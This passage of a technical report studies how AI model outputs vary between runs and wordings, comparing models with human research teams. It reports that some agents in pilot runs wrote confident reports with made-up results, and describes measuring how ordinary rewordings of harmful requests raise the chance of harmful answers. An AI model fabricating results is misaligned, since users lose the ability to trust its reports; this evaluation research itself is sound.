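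Using few methods keeps the spread small, but the answers can still be centred on the wrong value. The model's median was close to the human median on the simpler questions about clients' volume and market orders, but farther from it on the more complex questions. In the recalculated estimates, the median annual change in market efficiency was −4.8% for the human teams and +3.5% for the model's runs. In the original estimates the medians were closer, at −1.1% and −0.2%. Huang and colleagues also compared the model with the best human work, choosing teams by credentials, reproducible code and peer ratings. The human medians hardly changed, though only eight teams qualified.

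If the people were right about market efficiency, the model's error was mostly bias rather than variance. Running it another thousand times would then produce similar answers, and their agreement would look like strong evidence that they were correct.

### Economists on immigration policy

Another comparison also found longer tails on the human side. Serafin Grundl, an economist at the Federal Reserve, compared 146 human research teams with three AI agents. Both groups estimated how eligibility for DACA, a US programme that shields some immigrants who arrived as children from deportation, affected full-time employment. According to RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026), everyone did three versions of the task. They had almost complete freedom in the first, had to follow a set research design in the second, and also received cleaned data in the third. In the first version, the IQR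 of the human estimates was 3.1 percentage points.

According to the abstract of Grundl's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, the median estimates of AI systems and people were generally similar. Estimates differed substantially between runs of the AI systems, but the human distributions had wider tails. RM Compare adds that the same system could estimate a positive effect in one run and a negative effect in another.

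Marginal Revolution suggests this could mean that the AI systems had fewer hallucinations. That is possible, but the finance study points to another explanation. People may have used a wider variety of methods, including more bad ones and perhaps more unusually good ones. RM Compare makes a related point about the versions with a set design, in which the AI systems built very similar datasets. If the design is flawed, the AI systems will produce tightly grouped wrong answers, with few differing results to reveal the flaw.

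Grundl also had three AI models review the work in 300 groups, each containing one human submission and three from AI systems. All three reviewers ranked the human submissions last on average. Two, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were also competitors. The third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no entry and gave the same ranking, so models favouring their own work can't fully explain the result. But language models may share tastes in code and writing, and an average rank doesn't measure how bad the worst submissions were.

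### What feedback did to the spread of 150 agents

Gao and Xiao tested whether feedback narrows the spread of a model's estimates, as it does for people. They ran 150 agents, 100 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Unlike the model in the finance study, these agents could explore the data themselves. The data were about seven billion rows of trades and price quotes for a fund that tracks the US stock market. Each agent estimated six trends, and the IQR of the estimates ranged from 0.43 percentage points a year for the quoted spread (the gap between buying and selling prices) to 10.69 for trading volume.

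The results for volume were also far from normal, but they had almost no tail. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6%. Within each group the agents agreed almost exactly. The overall average, about 1.8%, is far from both groups' estimates, and the kurtosis of two such clusters is about 1.2, well below the 3 of a normal distribution. Most of the disagreement arose because the question did not specify dollars or shares.

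The choice of model mattered too. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one standard statistic and all of the Opus agents used another. A company that switches models may therefore get a different typical answer from the same instructions.

After the first round, each agent received written reviews from two AI reviewers and could revise its work. In a third round, each agent saw the five reports with the highest ratings and could revise again. The IQRs changed as follows:

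| Yearly trend in | Working alone | After peer review | After seeing top reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realized spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

Peer review barely changed the spread of the agents' estimates. After the reviews, 44% of the agents changed their estimate by more than half a percentage point a year, but each had received different criticisms, and roughly as many moved away from the median as towards it. In the human finance project, by contrast, four rounds of feedback cut the IQR by 47%.

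The top reports had a much stronger effect. Gao and Xiao report reductions in spread of 80% to 99%, but only for cases where agents converged on a measure. Across all agents, the spread fell on three questions, rose on two and stayed the same on one.

Even where the spread fell, the agents seem to have imitated the reports rather than learned from them. The top reports used different measures of trading volume. After reading them, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao see no analytical reason for these switches. On volatility, the proportion of agents that made a special adjustment for 2020 and 2022 rose from 1% to 96%. This sort of agreement is very weak evidence that the answer is right.

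### Agents whose results spread widely

Bertran and colleagues produced a much wider range of results. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, including the football one. Each run had to report the same precisely defined quantity, so that differences in results would not come from measuring different things. They also varied the instructions. Some described the hypothesis as implausible, some were neutral, and the most extreme encouraged the agent to hunt for a supportive result. A separate AI auditor read the full record of every run and rejected runs with serious faults in method.

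Even among the runs that passed, estimates of the same effect differed in direction. In one dataset, from US election surveys, some runs showed that watching more television news was associated with a closer match between people's political labels and their actual views, and others showed the reverse. Changing the instructions from the most sceptical to the most encouraging changed the share of runs that supported the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points.

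These results are compatible with the narrow spread in the finance study. Huang and colleagues ran one model repeatedly with one set of instructions. Bertran and colleagues mixed four models and five sets of instructions, which is closer to a population of different people. The narrow spread therefore describes one model used in one way. If a thousand employees each write their own instructions, they will probably see a much wider range of results. Alex Imas, an economist at Chicago Booth, makes a similar point in slides about AI agents that represent buyers and sellers. He expects the agents to vary because the people behind them do, and thinks that differences in people's skill at using them may become a new source of inequality.

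The auditor rejected a third of all runs, and these rejections may matter more than the spread. With neutral instructions, the rejection rate was 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 29% for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 Coder. The auditor was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have been lenient towards that model's work. In pilot runs, some agents wrote confident reports whose results were entirely made up, and others repeated the published finding from memory instead of analysing the data. A made-up result can fall exactly on the median, so measuring the spread won't reveal it.

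### From the size of an error to the harm it does

An invented but plausible figure can do more damage than an absurd one. If an analyst reports that trading profits fell by six million percent in a year, someone will question it, but a reported rise of 3% when profits actually fell by 3% may be used in a decision without being checked. The comparisons in finance and economics measure how far an answer is from other answers, which is only loosely related to how much damage it would do.

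The medical benchmark NOHARM, which David Wu and colleagues introduced in *First, Do NOHARM* (2025), measures harm more directly. It uses real patient cases and grades a model's recommendations by the harm they could cause. The worst model's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 22.2% of cases.

Most of the harm came from omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed. Doctors also forget tests, so these errors are unlike the weird mistakes that Schneier and Sanders describe. An omission is hard to notice because everything the model wrote may be correct, so a reviewer has to know what should have been there. A reviewer who looks only for strange or offensive statements would miss most of the harm.

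### What these comparisons leave out

The finance study compares one model's repeated runs with the work of many people. O'Donovan (2026), in discussion slides on *AI "Errors"*, objects that the model's smaller spread may partly result from this choice of comparison. The human spread includes differences in skill, effort and taste between teams, while the model's spread comes from repeatedly sampling the same system. He argues that repeated runs should be compared with the same person's work on different days.

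Differences between people can make a group's answers vary much more than a model's, even when each person is as consistent as the model. Suppose each person's answers vary from day to day with a variance of 1, and a model's answers vary from run to run by the same amount. If people also differ from each other with a variance of 3, a sample of many people has a total variance of 4, so its standard deviation is twice the model's. Nobody has repeated the finance project with the same teams on different days.

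The right comparison depends on the decision. A company that replaces a single analyst should consider that analyst's own consistency and bias. A company that replaces 100 analysts with copies of one model exchanges the spread across many people for the spread of one system, so the comparison by Huang and colleagues applies. But that company also loses the variety among its analysts. A biased method used by one analyst in 100 affected about 1% of the work, whereas the same bias in the model affects nearly all of it.

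The conditions also differed. The human project took an estimated 27 person-years, and the teams had to write papers that justified their choices. The model in the finance study worked from one long prompt without seeing the data. O'Donovan suggests testing models that work with checklists or with another model as critic, and asks whether the narrow range of methods is a fault of the model or of the prompt. People usually have reviewers. In the human project, the four rounds of feedback cut the IDR by 68%, more than they cut the IQR. Comparing a model with people's unreviewed work therefore exaggerates the human tail for any workplace where colleagues check each other's results.

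None of these samples is large enough to reveal very rare failures. In 158 runs, a failure that occurs once in 100 runs has about an 80% chance of appearing at least once, while one that occurs once in 10,000 runs has a 1.6% chance. The human sample, with 164 teams, has the same limit. These studies can therefore compare the worst few percent of results from models and people, but the order could reverse among rarer results, and estimating rarer failures requires other methods. The models are also no longer current. People's estimates had a longer tail than those of GPT-5.2 and its contemporaries, but a newer model could behave differently.

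Finally, the human answers may be wrong. Nobody knows the true trends in the finance project. Huang and colleagues call any systematic departure from the human distribution an "AI error", but they take no position on which side is right, and they found that many human teams used a biased method. Published research is not a reliable standard either. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents list the defensible ways to analyse the data behind ten published papers and then run all of them. Five of the ten papers contained an explicit assurance of robustness that did not hold up in the paper's own data. AI agents also judged which alternatives were defensible, so this is evidence against those assurances but does not prove the findings false.

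O'Donovan proposes choosing a true answer for the finance questions and measuring how far people and models are from it. One way is to simulate trades with a known trend, say a decline of exactly 2% a year, and give the simulated data to the people and the models. Anyone can then calculate the error in each estimate without using agreement among the human teams as a substitute for the truth.

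## Measuring how much results vary between identical runs

In the finance study, one of the model's 158 identical runs gave an estimate of 213% a year, while most gave a few percent. Someone who had seen only one run could not have known whether it was typical without sending the same request many times and comparing the results. It also helps to know why the results differ, since a company can switch off only some of the causes.

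### How sampling gives different answers

The probabilities from which the software draws each token come from scores. The model computes a score z for every token, and the software converts the scores as follows:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the software favours high-scoring tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next actions, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. (They treat each action as one token for simplicity.) The probabilities depend on the temperature as follows:

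| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of a denial from about 1 in 52 to about 1 in 1,260, even though the model and its scores stay the same.

Many systems also truncate the distribution before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In both cases the software sets the probabilities of the other tokens to zero and scales up those of the kept tokens to total 1. With a temperature of 1 and p = 0.9, the agent above would keep its first three actions, so it could not deny the request at this step.

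Truncation matters because outputs are long. If harmful tokens had a combined probability of 0.1% at every step, a 1,000-token output would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. But truncation removes improbable tokens, and harmful tokens are not always improbable. If the model gave a wrongful denial a probability of 20%, truncation would usually leave it in.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

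Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, identical requests often get different answers because of rounding. When a computer rounds as it adds, the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose it keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right gives 1,230, since each 4 disappears in the rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

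Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why a model's answer can depend on how busy the service is. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The lab gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

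Such tiny differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The researchers tested four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a set of competition maths problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. With higher-precision arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero.

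Operators can remove this source of variation by making the order of additions independent of batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 answers were identical. But the lab's version was 61.5% slower than normal, and LMSYS's own version was about 34% slower on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that widely used serving software has begun to adopt the method.

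Even then, two runs of an agent can differ because the world has changed between them. Hydari and Iqbal point out that no setting can keep a web page or database record the same. Repeatable outputs are also not inherently safer. If a model always gives the same disastrous answer to a request, everyone who sends that request will get it.

### From one token to a very bad run

Most differences between runs affect only the wording, but some change the result. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for single tokens that change the result. They generated one response from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and recorded the probable alternatives at each token. They then substituted each alternative in turn, had the model finish the response many times, and counted how often it reached each final answer. They used a statistical test to find points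 where the mix of final answers changed abruptly.

They found such forks in many answers across seven kinds of task, sometimes at punctuation marks. In one trivia question, the model was most likely to end with the correct name, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token. After that token, it nearly always ended with a wrong name, Mia Sara. *Forking Fast* (2026), which offers a version of the method that needs less computation, describes long stretches in which the odds of each final answer barely change, separated by sudden jumps.

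Forks could explain why a model's results might not follow a bell curve. If a small share of runs take a wrong turn, such as mistaking the live database for the test copy, the results form a mixture like the one in the first section, with most close together and a few far below. The risk grows with the number of forks, so a run with 20 forks, each with a 0.5% chance of going wrong, has a 9.5% chance of at least one wrong turn.

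Researchers have tested only part of this explanation. Bigelow and colleagues showed that one token can change an answer, and Yuan and colleagues showed that rounding differences can change a model's score. But both groups mostly studied answers that are either right or wrong, and did not measure how bad the wrong ones were. The idea that forks produce a separate group of disasters is therefore still an inference.

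### Sudden forks or gradual drift in agents

Agents may go wrong more gradually. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed 22 models that each attempted 108 office and technical tasks three times. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three complete runs, 12.5% succeeded every time, 65.0% failed every time and 22.5% had mixed results. The mixed pairs are useful because they allow researchers to compare successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task.

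For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. He scored each run's match with this list from 0 to 1, dividing the number of tools in both the run and the list by the number in either. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task. The link is modest, since the successful runs scored higher in only about 60% of the mixed pairs.

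Deviations also tended to follow each other. An unusual tool call raised the chance that the next call would be unusual by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. If those rates held throughout a run, an unusual call would be followed by four more in a row about 2.8% of the time, compared with 0.3% if calls were independent and the overall share of unusual ones were the same. Such drift would therefore make very long detours much more common, but it would not create a separate cluster of bad runs as a fork would.

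Lee's evidence against an early wrong turn as the main cause is weaker than it sounds. He argues that his data rule this out because successful and failed runs matched the usual tools about equally well in the first half. The gap between them was 0.011 a quarter of the way through, 0.012 at halfway and 0.015 at three-quarters, and only the last of these was statistically significant. The gap then grew to 0.039 by the end. The measure also ignores what the agent does with a tool. An agent that looks up the wrong customer in its second call has still used a usual tool, so the measure misses the error until it affects which tools the agent uses later.

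Other studies find that runs often diverge early. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), 60% of first differences between runs occurred within the first two steps. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a Llama model's runs had diverged by the second step in about half of the tasks, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. But agreement at that step predicted whether the final answer would be right little better than chance, so many early differences are probably just different ways to do the same task.

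Lee suggests watching agents for drift. He estimates that restarting the most-drifted third of mixed-result runs three-quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has tried this, and the estimate assumes that restarted runs would match the usual tools as well as successful runs do, and that this would make them succeed.

### How to run the test

To measure run-to-run variation, a company first chooses tasks that resemble its real work. It fixes the model version, settings, instructions and tools, and restores any files or databases to the same state before each run. Then it runs each task n times and records the number of successes, c. The success rate on each task is c/n, and the company should look at these rates individually before averaging them.

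Two summaries are common. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which all k succeed. With n runs per task, the usual estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average of } 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \text{average of } \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where the average is over tasks and $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The second formula counts the sets of k runs in which every run succeeded, as a share of all possible sets.

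Here is an example with two agents that have the same average:

| | Every task succeeds 90% of the time | Nine tasks in ten always succeed, one always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | Almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

The 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power. As with models B and A in the first section, a company can retry the first agent's failures, but it has to have people do the tasks that the second agent fails.

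Pass^k describes repeats of one task, so it does not give the chance of completing a job made up of several different tasks. If a job consists of eight tasks drawn at random from a large pool, both agents have a 43% chance of completing all eight.

A small number of runs makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 90% chance of succeeding at a task has a 59% chance of succeeding in all of five runs, but only a 12% chance of succeeding in all of 20. Some researchers estimate pass^k, the chance that k runs all succeed, by raising the observed success rate (c/n) to the power k, which overestimates it on average. For example, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses this method and reports a pass^20 of 11.75% for GPT-5.2, although the model succeeded in all 20 runs on only 44 of 507 tasks, or 8.7%.

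### What repeated tests have found

The gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time is often very large. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. An agent running on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% every time, so its results varied on roughly four tasks in ten.

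Newer models show the same pattern on business tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* covers 507 such tasks, each run 20 times. Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, the most of any model, but solved only 17.6% in all 20 runs (its pass^20). Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average success, at 58.3%, but second on pass^20, at 46.9%. A buyer comparing only average scores would have ranked it below models that are less reliable on repeated work.

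A model's overall score can be stable even when its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range coding model five times on 32 test scenarios. The total score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9, yet the model passed just 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one of Anthropic's Sonnet models passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs and passed half of those every time. Most of the 87 tasks got almost the same score on every run, so the variation came from a minority of them. Once those tasks are identified, further testing can concentrate on them.

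Better models can greatly reduce the variation. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, that each tried three times to find the cause of every software failure in a set of cases. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved in some attempts and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. One agent using Luna solved 62%, 69% and 76% of cases in its three passes, so a comparison based on a single pass could easily rank the worse system higher.

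Other failures recur on every attempt. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), agents worked through multi-stage analyses and had to decide how each case should proceed. In the "divert" category, 11 of 13 agents failed every task at least once in three attempts, and the failures persisted across attempts.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) also notes that an agent may be consistent because it keeps repeating the same failing plan. On a set of customer-service tasks, actions agreed much more closely between pairs of successful runs (a score of 0.95) than between pairs of failed runs (0.40), but the failed runs still had a good deal in common.

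### Whether removing randomness helps

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tested what makes computer-use agents inconsistent. They set the temperature to zero for three small models and removed the batch effect described above. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. All three models still succeeded on some runs of the same task and failed on others, so sampling can't be the only cause. The researchers suggest that removing randomness may also make an agent adapt less well to small changes on the screen.

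Clearer instructions helped more consistently. The researchers rewrote the tasks to state exactly what counted as success. The share solved three times out of three rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5, from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 36% to 38% for Kimi 2.5. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* likewise found that ambiguity in the task affected consistency more than the choice of model did. But Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues took their clarifications from the program that graded the results, and a real user has no such program to consult. (Rewording a request without adding information is a separate question, which the next section covers.)

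### How much of the error changes from run to run

Pass^k measures how often repeated runs all succeed. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) instead measured what share of a model's error changes from run to run. They split the error into squared bias, which repeats across runs, and variance, which does not, and called variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent part.

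If success on a task is scored as 1 and failure as 0, a model that fails with probability e has a mean squared error of e, a squared bias of e² and a variance of e(1 − e), so its variance share is 1 − e. For a set of tasks, the variance share is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the mean squared errors. In the earlier example, the agent that fails every task 10% of the time has a variance share of 0.9, and the agent that always fails the same tenth of tasks has a share of 0. If the same request leads to a disaster in one run in 1,000, variance accounts for 99.9% of the error.

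For multiple-choice questions, the main version of the measure compares probability distributions over the answers. If y is the correct answer, f is the distribution from one run and f̄ is the normalised geometric mean of those distributions, then

$$E[\text{CE}(y,f)] = D_{\text{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f) + E[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)]$$

CE is cross-entropy, which is large when a run gives the correct answer a low probability. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance. Hägele and colleagues got the same general results with squared error and with a right-or-wrong measure.

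The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. They generally took at least 30 samples per question, which they found was enough for stable estimates. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt between samples. Because the prompts differed, the measured variance on these questions overstates the variation between identical runs.

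Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions need longer reasoning and produce less consistent errors. According to *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026), earlier research found that the link between longer runs and failure largely reverses once difficulty is taken into account. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half still had a clearly higher variance share, although its average accuracy was similar. They did not establish why, and a run may be long because something in it has already gone wrong.

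As the Qwen3 models grew, variance made up a smaller share of their errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

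A better model can have a higher variance share. If bias² falls from 10 to 1 and variance from 10 to 4, the share rises from 50% to 80% while the total error falls by three-quarters. Like variance itself, the share does not describe the tail. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. For a buyer, the measure is more immediately useful for showing which errors another attempt might avoid. Averaging several answers reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged, as the section on generating several answers explains.

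### Consistency scores across 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency in how agents work as well as in their results. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that had passed a check for grading errors. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers acknowledge that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the higher temperatures some companies use.

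Their consistency score has three equally weighted parts. The first is the outcome score from the first section, the average of (2p − 1)². The second compares the mix and order of the agent's actions across runs. The third measures how much cost, time and other resources vary. It equals e^−CV, where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the types of resource. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the score is 0.61.

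With only five runs, the outcome score is too high. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but its expected score is 0.2 because chance makes the observed rates differ from 50%. An agent that fails every time also gets a perfect score, which may partly explain why smaller models often scored as well as larger ones or better. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more.

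Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents took similar types of action from run to run but often in a different order, and their use of resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and how well agents predict their own failures, improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. The improvement from Luna to Sol shows that consistency can rise quickly on some tasks, but two benchmarks and one comparison are too few to establish a general trend.

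Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score and treat it as a separate requirement that an agent must meet whatever its other scores. If safety counted equally with the other three parts, the agent from the first section that commits a grave violation in 1% of tasks would lose only 0.0025 from its overall score, and an improvement of 0.01 in consistency would offset that loss.

On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The newest models committed the fewest violations, and severe ones were rare. However, another language model judged what counted as a violation. The sample was also small: 26 tasks with five runs each give only 130 ordinary runs per model, so a violation that occurs once in 1,000 runs would have about a 12% chance of appearing at all.

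## Measuring how much results vary with the wording of a request

Sending an identical request many times shows how a model's results vary for that exact wording. But users ask for the same thing in different words, make typos, and often spread a request over several messages. A model can do well with the wording in a company's test and much worse with the wordings customers type, so prompt sensitivity, meaning how much results change with wording, needs a separate test.

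### A test with many wordings

The company takes one task, writes many versions of the request with the same meaning, and runs each version several times with everything else fixed. It then splits the variance in the results as in the first section, but with wordings in place of questions. If Y is the result of one run and W is the wording, the law of total variance gives

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_W\big(E[Y \mid W]\big) + E_W\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid W)\big]$$

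Var_W(E[Y | W]) is the variance of the average result across wordings. E_W[Var(Y | W)] is the average variance between runs of the same wording. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time with one wording and 50% with another, and users choose the two equally often. The total variance is 0.21, of which 0.04 comes from the wording and 0.17 from differences between runs of the same wording.

Each wording needs several runs because averages from a few runs differ by chance. With n runs per wording, the variance between the observed averages exceeds the true variance between wordings by the run-to-run variance divided by n. With five runs in this example, the excess is 0.034, almost as large as the true variance of 0.04, so the company should subtract it. With one run per wording, the company can't separate variation between wordings from variation between runs.

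Someone also has to check that the versions mean the same thing. If one version omits a detail, a different answer may be reasonable. Romanou and colleagues accepted a change only if the correct answer stayed the same and the question kept all the information needed to answer it. An AI judge checked samples of every type of change, and three experts also checked the riskiest types, such as typos and deleted words. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the question kept all the crucial information. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) avoids much of this problem by using a proposal and its negation, whose logical relation is exact.

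How much accuracy drops depends heavily on the type of rewording. The table shows some of Romanou and colleagues' results on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original wording to the worst change of that type, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and deleted words | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
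|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did little harm to any of these models except GPT-5, but another language model had written them. Romanou and colleagues suggest that this may make questions easier, because language models tend to standardise the text they rewrite. A company should therefore take its wordings from real customers' messages where it can, and leave the typos in.

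### One bad wording in a hundred

Suppose that users phrase a task in 100 equally common ways. With 99 of the wordings the model fails once in a million runs, and with the remaining one it fails one time in ten. The average failure rate is

$$\frac{99 \times 0.000001 + 0.1}{100} \approx 0.1\%$$

A company that tests one randomly chosen wording has a 99% chance of choosing a safe one. Repeating the test with that wording doesn't help, because 10,000 runs of a safe wording have a 99% chance of producing no failures. But 10,000 requests from users, whose wordings vary, would produce about ten failures.

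Spreading the runs over more wordings makes the company much more likely to see a failure. If it uses 1,000 runs on one random wording, it has about a 1% chance of seeing any failure, compared with 65% if it runs each of the 100 wordings ten times.

The variance split can be misleading. In this example, one wording causes 99.9% of the failures, but wording accounts for only about 10% of the total variance. The model succeeds nine times in ten even with that wording, so most of the variance is between runs of it. A company worried about rare failures should therefore also look at the failure rate of each wording.

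It should also retest the wordings that look worst. If all 100 wordings had a true failure rate of 1% and the company ran each 20 times, there would be an 82% chance that at least one would fail two or more times, an apparent failure rate of 10% or higher. A fresh set of runs would show whether that wording is really worse.

### Ordinary rewrites of harmful requests

Angell and colleagues found differences between wordings as large as those in the example. They took 309 harmful requests that a safe model should refuse and had another model, Grok-3, rephrase each one 25 times in ordinary ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. They then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version, using a method, explained in the next section, that can measure very small probabilities.

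Rewriting a request often changed this probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for the small open model Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewrite. For another, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about five in a trillion to one in 670. An ordinary test would miss many of these differences, since a model that fails once in 8 million runs and one that fails once in 670 will both usually show no failures in 100 runs.

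These are the worst of 25 noisy estimates, and picking the highest tends to exaggerate the effect. But when the researchers sampled answers to the worst rewrites directly, harmful answers did appear sooner. A few rewrites replaced a word with a near-synonym that some readers might find stronger, so not every pair is equivalent. The models were small and open, and an AI judge decided which answers were harmful. Nobody has shown that ordinary business requests produce differences this large.

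The researchers also used their estimates to predict how bad the worst unseen request would be. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose query risk is at most τ, then among n new requests

$$P(\text{worst query risk} > \tau) = 1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if 1% of requests have a query risk above one in ten, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new requests will have a risk that high. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewrites, and the estimate predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. But they split the rewrites at random, so almost every request had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk of new kinds of request would be harder.

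### Easy questions and their close variants

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can answer easy questions every time. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 groups. Each group contains an original question, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or the layout of the picture. The variants need the same reasoning but may have different answers, so the benchmark tests slightly more than the effect of paraphrasing.

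The researchers ran each prompt six times on 18 models. Their main score multiplies the pass^4 estimates for a group's four prompts to estimate the probability that a model answers all four correctly in four runs each, or 16 times in a row. This standard is strict, since a model with one wrong answer in its 24 runs on a group scores only one third for that group.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try but averaged only 86% on the 16-answer score. The table includes more models.

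| Model | One try | Same prompt, four out of four | Four prompts, 16 out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

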